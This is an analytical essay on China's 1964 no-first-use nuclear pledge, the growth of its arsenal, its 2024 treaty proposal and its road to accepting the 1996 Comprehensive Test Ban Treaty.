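On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons except in reply to a nuclear attack, a policy known as no first use. The pledge was Beijing's alternative to the test ban, since China could accept it and still build nuclear weapons. China asked for nothing in return, kept the pledge through the Soviet threats of 1969, and in 2024 proposed turning it into a treaty.

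### The declaration of 16 October

China announced both the test and the pledge in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), much of which justifies the test. The government wrote that every sovereign state had a right to self-defence and that American threats had forced China to act. It pointed to missile submarines in the Taiwan Strait, nuclear submarines in Japan, and the several dozen underground tests that the United States had carried out since signing the test ban treaty, which China again called a "big fraud". The tests were real, and China had predicted them in 1963. But China exaggerated when it charged that Washington was giving West Germany nuclear weapons through the multilateral force, a planned fleet that NATO never built.

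China said its bomb was meant to break the nuclear monopoly and to eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. It argued that states with the bomb were "very haughty" because others lacked it, and that once their opponents had it too, nuclear blackmail would lose much of its force and abolition would become more likely. The claim about blackmail is plausible, since a state that can strike back is harder to threaten. Events since then count against the claim about abolition, as nine states now have nuclear weapons and none of the five that had them in 1964 has given them up. Any other state could have used China's argument, including India after its defeat by China in 1962.

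China pledged in one sentence not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It made no exception for an invasion of China, a war over Taiwan or an attack with chemical weapons.

China also called again for a summit of all countries on abolishing nuclear weapons. Zhou Enlai's plan of August 1963 had opened with four sweeping measures, but the new proposal began with a single step. The nuclear powers, and states that might soon join them, would promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. Governments could have agreed to this without dismantling anything. Taken literally, the promise went further than China's own pledge, because it ruled out nuclear retaliation too. But a state under nuclear attack would hardly have felt bound by a promise its attacker had just broken.

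The summit never took place. In *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964), Lyndon Johnson told Americans not to overestimate the test's military significance. Burr notes that opinion in Washington had varied widely on how a nuclear-armed China would behave, and that some analysts at the State Department and the RAND Corporation had expected it to be "cautious".

### Three days of drafting

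Zhou supervised both the test and the statement. He set out the choices on 21 September 1964 in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*. China could test that autumn, or wait until the following April or May and combine the test with a drop from an aircraft. It could also delay until a second base was ready and missile and warhead production had begun. Mao preferred to test early. "Since it will scare people, let's do it earlier," he said, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a history of Chinese military strategy by the political scientist Taylor Fravel.

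At 1:30 a.m. on 11 October, Zhou wrote to Mao and other leaders that everything was ready and that preparations for "publicity and political struggle" after the explosion were under way (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al*, 1964). The same day he began work on the statement with officials from the foreign ministry, the general staff and the commission that ran the nuclear programme. On 13 October he explained what he wanted to the editor of *People's Daily*, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy director of the party's propaganda department. They finished a draft that day, and on 14 October Zhou sent it to Mao and the other top leaders for approval.

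Critics have some reason to call the pledge propaganda, given who wrote it. William Alberque, a former director of NATO's arms control centre, argues in a 2025 paper for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, that it was propaganda meant to distract the world from outrage at the test and from the fact that China had suddenly abandoned its claim that it would not seek nuclear weapons. Neither point fits the record well, since China had announced its nuclear plans in 1958 and Rusk was disappointed by how little outrage the test caused.

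The pledge also fit what Chinese leaders had been saying for years. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), a study based on Chinese-language sources, quotes Zhou as saying in 1957 that the nuclear force "should not be large" and that China was not racing the nuclear powers. In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Leaders who thought a few bombs would frighten any enemy had little use for a large arsenal or a plan to strike first. They may have needed only three days to prepare the statement because they already agreed on this.

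### Why the pledge suited a weaker power

A test ban is hardest on the state that has tested least, because it limits what that state can develop while it is behind. A no-first-use pledge restricts only when a state may use its nuclear weapons. A state that is behind can still test, build and deploy whatever it likes, so it remains free to catch up.

China gave up almost nothing by making the pledge. In October 1964 it had no missile that could carry its bomb, and a first strike on either superpower would have invited its own destruction. The United States would have given up a great deal by promising the same. It had committed to defending Western Europe against a larger Soviet army, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and had considered using them against China. The Chinese proposal therefore shared the feature that China disliked in the test ban, a single rule for every state that would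 restrict some far more than others.

Critics object that no first use favours the side with the stronger conventional (non-nuclear) forces. A state that expects to lose a conventional war may deter one by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and if it gives up that threat, a stronger neighbour has less to fear from attacking. Alberque's examples are NATO facing the Soviet army, South Korea facing the North's artillery, and Pakistan facing India. He thinks the chance of American involvement, perhaps with nuclear weapons, also helps to deter China from attacking Taiwan.

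This is a good objection. A ban on first use reduces the danger of nuclear war only if it does not make conventional wars between nuclear powers more likely, since such a war could turn nuclear despite the ban. China's 1964 statement did not address this risk.

But China kept its pledge even when the military balance was against it. After the border clashes of 1969, it faced a much better equipped Soviet army along a long frontier. By Alberque's reasoning, it should then have threatened to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese military did propose tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, according to Zhang, but the leadership left the pledge in place.

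The objection is stronger today. China gave up little by making the promise in 1964 because it was too weak to gain anything by striking first. It might also sacrifice little by keeping the promise in a war over Taiwan, since it could hope to win without nuclear weapons.

### What the pledge required of Chinese forces

Fravel explains in ThePrint that the pledge gave China's missile force its task. A state that will not strike first has to withstand a nuclear attack and then answer it. This has several consequences:

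1. Some of its weapons must survive an attack that the enemy has planned and timed.
2. Its leaders, or people with authority to act for them, must survive too, and their orders must reach the launch crews.
3. The remaining missiles must be able to reach something the enemy values and get past its defences.
4. The warheads that arrive must do more damage than the enemy is willing to suffer. They do not have to destroy its remaining weapons, so large bombs aimed at cities are enough.

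The size of such a force depends on how many warheads must reach their targets. If China has *N* missiles with one warhead each, a share *s* of them survives the attack, and a share *p* of the survivors gets through, then *N* × *s* × *p* warheads arrive. Suppose four are enough, which was Mao's figure for West Germany. If one missile in ten survives and half of those get through, China needs 80 missiles. If the enemy gets better at finding missiles and only one in twenty survives, and only a quarter of those get through its defences, China needs 320.

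These shares are invented, but they show why the pledge sets no fixed limit on the arsenal. The number of missiles China needs depends on what its enemy can do. China could quadruple its force without changing its policy, so outsiders cannot easily tell from numbers alone whether the policy has changed.

China's planners put the survival of their missiles first, keeping most of them in tunnels and silos and later adding missiles on trucks and submarines. China's military textbooks also adopted the no-first-use rule. A 1996 text on the strategy of the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, mentions no first use eighteen times. It teaches the principle of "gaining control by striking afterwards" and allows a nuclear counterattack only after an enemy nuclear state has attacked China.

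### The arsenal under Mao and Deng

China's nuclear forces under Mao and Deng Xiaoping were small, as the pledge implied, but for many years they lacked some of the capabilities it required. In 1965 the leadership approved a plan to build four types of missile in eight years. The shortest-range type could reach the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range, the DF-5, was intended to reach the continental United States. After 1969 China concentrated on the Soviet Union and rushed the warhead for one medium-range missile into production before a proof test. The DF-5 did not enter service until the early 1980s, so for more than fifteen years after the pledge China could not have answered an American nuclear attack with a missile strike on the American mainland.

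Zhang writes that Chinese leaders judged their nuclear force of the 1980s sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities. They then stopped enlarging it and producing fissile material, although the force had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was by then close to being an ally.

In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*), but China did not come close. Its decision to stop expanding the arsenal is the best evidence that its leaders took their doctrine seriously. The evidence is not conclusive, because Deng wanted to spend money on economic growth and so had a good reason to save on weapons whatever he thought about first use.

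The old force was also vulnerable. Its long-range missiles used liquid fuel, which crews had to load before launch, so an enemy might destroy them on the ground. China relied heavily on hiding them. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not be sure of destroying every launcher in tunnels spread across wide mountain ranges. Secrecy gave China some of the protection that the superpowers got from large numbers. This gives China a military reason for refusing to disclose the size of its arsenal, since a small force is safer when an enemy cannot count or find it.

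### Whether to believe the promise

Inspectors cannot verify a no-first-use pledge the way they can count missiles, because it concerns what a leader will do in a war. Alberque concludes that no such pledge can be entirely credible. In 1993 Russia abandoned the pledge the Soviet Union had made in 1982, and in 2016 and 2019 India openly discussed dropping its own.

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges and concludes that an adversary believes such a pledge only if relations are already fairly friendly or the state that made it has no means of striking first. For a long time China had almost nothing that could reach the American mainland, so Washington had little reason to worry. But to keep its promise and still deter the United States, China needed long-range missiles that could survive an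 attack. It could also fire those missiles first, so its rivals trust the pledge less as China's ability to retaliate improves.

Sceptics often cite a secret Chinese military textbook of 2004, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*. According to one passage, if a stronger, nuclear-armed enemy were inflicting heavy and sustained conventional attacks on China, the missile force might "lower the threshold" of nuclear coercion by announcing targets and holding launch exercises, to frighten the enemy into stopping. After the book leaked, early American and Japanese reports claimed that it called for a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

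In *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use*, Kulacki (2014) translates the passage and reads it as a plan for a bluff, because it covers preparations for making a threat but none for carrying it out. Two pages after the passage, the book it comes from instructs officers to launch nuclear missiles only after an enemy has attacked China with nuclear weapons. Advisers from China's nuclear weapons laboratory told Kulacki that the political leadership would be unlikely to approve the bluff, even in a desperate war.

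Kulacki's reading fits the text better than the early reports do. But the bluff he describes still weakens the pledge, because it would work only if the enemy doubted that China would keep its word. China would also be using a nuclear threat to extract a concession, which it had always condemned as nuclear blackmail. It could reply that it only meant to stop an attack on itself, but NATO said the same about its own threat to use nuclear weapons first.

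Another doubt arose in April 2013, when China left the pledge out of a defence white paper. James Acton wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research institute, that the omission was hard to understand unless China was rethinking its policy. He also noted that a Chinese ambassador had just said China "has adhered" to the pledge, which left it unclear whether the policy still applied. His suspicion was reasonable at the time, but China has since repeated the pledge plainly, most prominently in its arms control white paper of November 2025.

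According to Kristensen and colleagues, some Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in a war over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival.

In separate work, Talmadge explains how a government that meant its promise might break it. In a conventional war, American strikes could threaten China's ability to retaliate, even if Washington did not intend them to. China's leaders might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm them, and see a limited nuclear strike as their least bad option. China's pledge not to strike first "under any circumstances" commits it to losing its nuclear forces in such a war without using them, but no outsider can know whether its leaders would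 accept that.

### The arsenal in 2026

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, by Zhang's figures, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that it has about 620. According to Mahmud's *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same number for January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier.

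The table below uses the estimates in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use.

| State | Military stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 620 | about 34 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |

The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add 75 to 95 a year to reach that number, several times as many as SIPRI thinks it added in 2025. The Pentagon reported that production had slowed in 2024. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon's estimates have tended to be too low, and quotes an American general who said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Schneider overlooks the 1984 forecast, which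 was far too high. No estimate is firm, because China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and they do not know how many of those silos contain missiles.

The silos are the most visible change. Since 2020 China has built about 320 of them for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, in three fields in its northern deserts. Crews do not have to fuel these missiles before launch, so they can fire them quickly. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading, though crews may have loaded the missiles unobserved.

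The Pentagon concludes from the silos and China's growing number of early-warning satellites that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The Chinese term for this means "early warning counterstrike". In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from the published account whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

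Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves that China has become more aggressive in its posture. China may simply want to be able to disperse its missiles and launch them quickly in a crisis. The United States and Russia can both launch on warning, and both call this stabilising. China also still seems to keep nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. Its leaders have recently had reasons to be careful about handing warheads over to the missile force. They have purged its commanders, and American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

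Launch on warning is compatible with no first use if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already fired. If the warning is false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its pledge. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty had to judge the report to be false. A force that waits for the first explosion cannot make this mistake, but it risks losing more of its missiles.

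Zhang thinks the doctrine has stayed the same despite a change of adversary. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016 it decided the size of the new force. American missile defences and weapons able to destroy missiles before launch had made China's leaders doubt that a small force would survive. The location of the silo fields supports this account, because they lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

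Tong Zhao, another specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, sees a broader motive. According to Semafor's summary of his May 2026 article, Beijing acted largely on a belief that looking weak invited American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". If Zhao is right, China is building part of its arsenal for political effect, beyond what retaliation requires. He adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy, so outsiders can hardly be sure of it. The Pentagon also reports that China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons. These would be more useful in a limited nuclear war than for retaliation against cities, and are hard to explain by Zhang's account alone.

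### The treaty proposal of 2024

In July 2024 China proposed a treaty among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. That treaty, concluded in 1968, binds all its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. China had privately sent the other four a draft on no first use in 1994. It presented the new version to a meeting preparing the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) contains these terms:

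- No party would be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party, at any time or under any circumstances.
- All parties would support a separate treaty against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states and nuclear-free zones.
- Any party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.
- The treaty would have no time limit, and parties could not attach reservations.

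China took the withdrawal clause in its proposed no-first-use treaty almost word for word from the 1963 treaty, which it had called a fraud, but left out the three months' notice. Under the draft, a government could withdraw in the middle of a war and use nuclear weapons the same day. China's own pledge does not allow withdrawal, so the proposed treaty would bind its parties less strictly than China says it binds itself. The draft has no provision for verification and leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

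China now also uses a form of the survival argument, which it attacked in 1963. The draft opens with the conviction that nuclear war would have devastating consequences for all humanity. In January 2022 the leaders of the five powers jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In April 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry called no first use a "logical first step" in carrying out that statement. This is a fair challenge to governments that sign such a statement and still plan for first use. They would answer that they threaten first use to prevent war, and that giving up the threat might cause one.

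Alberque argues that the treaty would weaken extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. China openly wants this. In a statement collected by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, China (2025) said that no first use would reduce the reliance of "relevant non-nuclear-weapon States" on nuclear deterrence. Two weeks after the proposal, a Chinese state newspaper discussed it in a commentary headlined *Why 'extended deterrence' should be abolished* (2024). Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, would lose a protection that China does not need. If they built nuclear weapons in response, the treaty would have increased the number of nuclear powers.

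Alberque also thinks the treaty would stop a state from answering a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, an option the other four powers keep open. Above all, he sees the proposal as a distraction from China's build-up. He wants China to declare how many warheads it has or plans to have, pledge to produce no more fissile material for weapons, and join arms control talks.

Beijing replies that its policy has not changed. In its 2025 white paper, it said it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and will never engage in a nuclear arms race. In June 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Chen Xi, called China's nuclear posture "stable, consistent and predictable" and dismissed talk of a build-up as "unfounded speculation and propaganda". In its April 2026 report to the review conference, China said it keeps its forces at a "moderate"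 level of alert, would raise that level under nuclear threat, and would counterattack if it suffered a nuclear attack.

China can fairly point out that the United States and Russia each have at least six times as many warheads, but its denial of a build-up is not believable when anyone can buy satellite pictures of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues note that China has never defined a "minimum" or an "arms race", so nobody can show that it has broken its word on either. The old military case for secrecy is weaker for missiles in fixed silos, because an enemy already knows where they are.

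The American analyst Adam Mount (2024) thinks that the United States is unlikely to make a similar pledge and that China's build-up raises serious doubts about the Chinese one. He still sees value in talks. Both governments could change their plans and forces to depend less on first use, and each could learn what the other thinks nuclear weapons are for. He thinks this would matter more than another declaration.

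On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, much as China had in 1964. China has refused three-way arms talks and offers an agreement on no first use instead, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that the three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and promised further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement on arms control.

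## How China came to accept limits on testing

In September 1996 China became the second state, after the United States, to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. China has never joined the 1963 treaty or ratified the 1996 one, which is not in force, but it has announced no nuclear test since 29 July 1996.

### From the United Nations seat to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

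On 25 October 1971, the General Assembly gave Beijing China's seat at the United Nations. China at first used the seat mainly to attack the superpowers' agreements, and it kept testing in the atmosphere. It joined the disarmament conference in Geneva only in 1980. On 16 October of that year, sixteen years to the day after its first test, China carried out its last atmospheric test, which was also the last by any state.

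On 21 March 1986 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, promised that China would conduct no more atmospheric tests. China thus took on the main duty of the 1963 treaty without having to sign a text it had denounced for more than twenty years. It gave up little by then, because it had been testing underground since 1969 and had already exploded its largest bombs.

Several other nuclear agreements that China signed did not restrict it much either. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, list treaties on outer space, the seabed, Antarctica and nuclear-free zones, and note that none of them limited China's arsenal or how China deployed it.

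China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, after attacking it for years. It joined as a recognised nuclear power, a privileged status the treaty reserves for states that tested before 1967. Gill and Medeiros connect the decision with Beijing's effort to repair its reputation after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France joined a few months later, so refusing would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

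### What China asked for in Geneva

The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and France had also paused testing. On 5 October 1993 China exploded a bomb and declared on the same day that it would work for a complete test ban "no later than 1996". Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. Rebecca Johnson, a British disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks as they happened, writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that the Chinese delegation often complained of being rushed and kept repeating the 1996 date to make clear that it also meant no earlier than 1996.

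The table compares China's main demands with the treaty that it signed.

| Issue | What China wanted | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Small explosions | A ban on any weapon test that releases nuclear energy | A ban on all nuclear explosions, with no minimum size |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Permission for the nuclear powers to hold them | A ban, which a review conference may reconsider every ten years |
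| Use of nuclear weapons | Pledges of no first use and of no use against non-nuclear states | Nothing |
| Evidence for an inspection | Data from the international monitoring system, without national intelligence | Either kind of data |
| Vote for an inspection | Two-thirds of a 51-member council | 30 of the 51 members |
| Entry into force | Ratification by every state able to test | Ratification by 44 named states, including all of those |

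Of the five nuclear powers, China took the strictest public position on small explosions. The other four wanted to keep some very small tests, which they said they needed to make sure their weapons were safe and would work. By Johnson's account, the United States wanted to allow yields equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China feared that it lacked the technology for the smallest of these tests, according to the Acronym Institute, which Johnson directed. A loophole for such tests would have helped only its rivals. Diplomats in Geneva understood that if the treaty set a threshold, China would want one of perhaps 500 tons, higher than anyone else's.

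China had made a similar complaint in 1963, when the partial ban let the advanced states continue testing underground. This time it got what it asked for, mostly through the efforts of others. In June 1995 France announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific, which set off boycotts and protests around the world. American campaigners pressed President Clinton to give up small tests. France and the United States both accepted a ban with no threshold that August, though France still resumed testing in September. In March 1996 China dropped its own wording and accepted an Australian text that the others already supported.

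The advanced states still kept some of their advantage, because the treaty allows computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze a little plutonium without starting a chain reaction. The United States announced a series of these experiments in 1995, before the negotiations had finished. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had chaired the talks in 1994, complained that advanced nations discard a weapon or activity once they no longer need it, then "move to ban that weapon or activity for the rest of the world".

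China fought longest for the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, which use nuclear devices for jobs such as mining and excavation. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. Few delegations were convinced. The Americans and Soviets had tried such explosions and abandoned them, and an excavation device is essentially the same as a bomb. India weakened China's position by proposing the same right for any state that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which would have covered India's own 1974 test.

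On 6 June 1996 Sha said that China could accept a "temporary ban", a description that the review clause in the table allowed. The clause has had no effect so far, because the ten years begin only when the treaty enters into force. Many delegates had assumed that China's demand for peaceful explosions was a bargaining chip. Gill and Medeiros suspect that it also gave the Chinese military a possible way to keep testing and slowed the talks while the military finished its programme. The timing supports this suspicion, since China tested again two days after Sha's concession and announced that only one more test would follow.

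The Independent reported during the last summer of the talks that China, supported by India, feared the West would use inspections of Chinese sites to gather intelligence. China particularly objected to inspections based on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources, because the United States had far more of these than any other state. It lost on this point but secured a voting rule that made inspections harder to approve than Washington wanted. CAPSS (2026), an Indian military research centre, records that Sha was still complaining about the use of such intelligence after the United Nations had adopted the treaty. He also regretted that the text contained no promise about the first use of nuclear weapons.

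China had more success with the rule on entry into force. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which summarises a report by a member of the Chinese delegation, lists this rule and the abuse of inspections as the two issues on which China held out most firmly. China insisted that the treaty take effect only once every state able to test had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain and Russia wanted much the same. The rule allows any one of 44 states to block the treaty, and several still do.

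### India takes up the old Chinese argument

India had taken part in the test ban talks from the start, but by early 1996 it was preparing to reject the treaty. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that the recent decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely had made it legitimate for a few states to possess nuclear weapons. India demanded that the test ban take effect only with a commitment to nuclear disarmament within ten years. China had responded to the 1963 treaty in much the same way, alleging a nuclear monopoly and demanding the abolition of nuclear weapons, but in 1996 it was one of the states trying to persuade India to join.

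Johnson calls this tactic "best versus good". To judge whether a government sincerely wants the better outcome, she would ask whether it works towards that outcome or mentions it only when the lesser one is within reach. Zhou Enlai's 1963 plan does poorly by this standard, because it came only after the three powers had initialled their treaty.

China held its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996, the day the negotiators reconvened in Geneva, and announced a moratorium from the next day. In the accompanying statement, printed in Qin (1996), *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*, the government still appealed to the nuclear powers to give up deterrence, promise no first use and bring home the weapons they kept abroad. It also wanted a halt to missile defences that upset the strategic balance, and a convention to destroy all nuclear weapons. Zhou had asked for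 several of these things in 1963, when China used them as grounds for refusing a treaty, but in 1996 it stopped testing first and attached no conditions.

India blocked the comprehensive test ban treaty in Geneva, where every member had to agree, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China signed on 24 September, the first day it could. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

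### Four explanations and two dates

Any explanation has to account for both China's promise in October 1993 and its halt to testing in July 1996. Gill and Medeiros think the leadership had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier to sign the treaty, perhaps expecting to continue testing until it took effect. Scholars and participants have suggested four reasons for the change, and each implies a different time for China to stop.

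| Explanation | When China should have stopped |
|---|---|
| It had enough test data | When its designers finished their programme, whatever other states did |
| Its experts came to believe that arms control made China safer | Gradually, as the experts gained influence, and without a crisis |
| Refusing had become costly to its reputation | When the other nuclear powers had stopped and China was alone |
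| Its economy depended on good relations | When its partners threatened to withhold money or trade |

The need for data explains the last three years of testing well. China held six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its usual rate. Two were in July and August, months in which it had never tested before. Its scientists were evidently working to a deadline that the US Congress had set in 1992, when it made September 1996 the target for a treaty. People in the weapons programme told the leadership that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They pointed out that the other powers had tested far more, and that the Americans were spending heavily to maintain their weapons without tests.

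The scientists may have been too pessimistic. In 1999 the Chinese government said that it had mastered the design of small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. It was rebutting an American congressional report that claimed China had stolen the design of an advanced American warhead, so it had reason to boast. Gill and Medeiros treat both claims cautiously, but think that China's designers may have been further along than Western analysts had assumed. If so, China's 45 tests made it easier for the leadership to overrule the scientists, though that does not explain why it wanted to.

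China's concern for its reputation fits both dates better. In October 1993 China was the only nuclear power still testing, and it was again after France finished testing in January 1996. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, protested formally. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with it against the military. When China announced its moratorium, it called the decision a response to the appeal of non-nuclear states.

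Before it accepted limits, China put up with a great deal of criticism for testing. On 11 May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, agreed that the nuclear powers should exercise "utmost restraint" in testing. China tested four days later. It seems to have been willing to damage its reputation for the sake of a few more tests, but not to be the state that wrecked the treaty.

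The one good piece of evidence for the economic explanation is that Japan suspended its grants to China after the test of May 1995. Some analysts believe that China cancelled a test planned for that autumn to avoid losing more aid. But China tested three more times after the suspension, and Japan never cut the low-interest loans that made up most of its aid. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating new loans of about $5.3 billion. China's wider need for calm abroad dated from the economic reforms of the late 1970s, so it cannot explain by itself why China stopped testing in 1996.

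The remaining explanation is that China's experts changed their minds. Alastair Iain Johnston, an American political scientist, examined this idea in a January 1996 article, "Learning versus adaptation". A government adapts when it changes its behaviour to suit new circumstances but keeps its aims and beliefs. It learns when its beliefs change, for example when it concludes that accepting limits can make it safer. Writing before China had signed, Johnston found much more adaptation than learning. In *Social States* (2008), he argued that China signed mainly because it cared about its standing among other states, and that material rewards and threats explain little.

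China's arms control experts grew in number and influence during these years, but the Foreign Ministry set up its arms control department only in 1997, after the decision. Zou Yunhua, an officer who served on the delegation in Geneva and was one of the best-placed experts, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". This was a forecast of what other states would do, and a government can act on such a forecast without believing that the ban is good for it. Gill and Medeiros observe that China justified its decision by its national interest, not by shared security.

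China does seem to have changed its mind on one subject, the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 it dismissed Moscow's warning about proliferation, but in the 1990s the Foreign Ministry counted support for non-proliferation among the treaty's benefits. However, China's interests had also changed, since a barrier to new nuclear powers would have stopped China itself in 1963 but might have stopped India in 1996.

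Most of the evidence therefore suggests that China adapted to circumstances rather than changed its beliefs. Other states' decisions to stop testing determined when China accepted limits, and its last six tests made those limits tolerable. The treaty also let China build any number of weapons from designs it had already tested. Arnett, writing for SIPRI, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy, but noted that improving missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than improving warheads. Accepting a limit on the size of its arsenal would be stronger evidence that China's beliefs had changed.

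### No to three-way limits

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988, as Gill and Medeiros record, it was asking for "drastic" cuts instead, and later it hinted at conditions on the quality of weapons as well. The United States and Russia have since cut their stockpiles by more than four-fifths from early-1980s levels, which more than meets the original condition.

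China now objects to joining nuclear disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In August 2025, after President Trump said he wanted China in talks with Russia, the Foreign Ministry called the idea unreasonable and unrealistic on those grounds. After New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, the ministry expressed regret, repeated that China's forces were on a different scale, and said it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

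The argument has force, because New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. The same ceiling for China would permit a large build-up, while a freeze at present levels would keep it permanently behind. But China has not said what ratio it would accept, or how far the other two must cut their arsenals before it joins. China has changed its condition once before, so Washington has some reason to doubt that any cut would be enough.

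China offers a treaty on no first use, and in November 2023 it held a round of arms control talks with the United States. It suspended those talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A Washington Post article, relayed by RBC-Ukraine (2026), therefore went too far in claiming that China refuses to talk about arms control at all.

### Accusations of secret tests

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons. He said it had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had muffled them by "decoupling". This means exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity, so that much less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock and distant instruments record a weaker signal. The test-ban treaty organisation's network can reliably identify explosions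 only above about 500 tons, so it could miss a small decoupled one.

The Americans have published details of one event. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the area of the Chinese test site, some 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he thought the tremor could still have been natural.

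The treaty organisation, which runs the station, found two very small events twelve seconds apart but said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. According to Mondo's *Svjetska sila u tajnosti izvela nuklearni test* (2026), a Montenegrin summary of British reporting, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington saw no sign of a test in satellite images but acknowledged that China might have hidden one.

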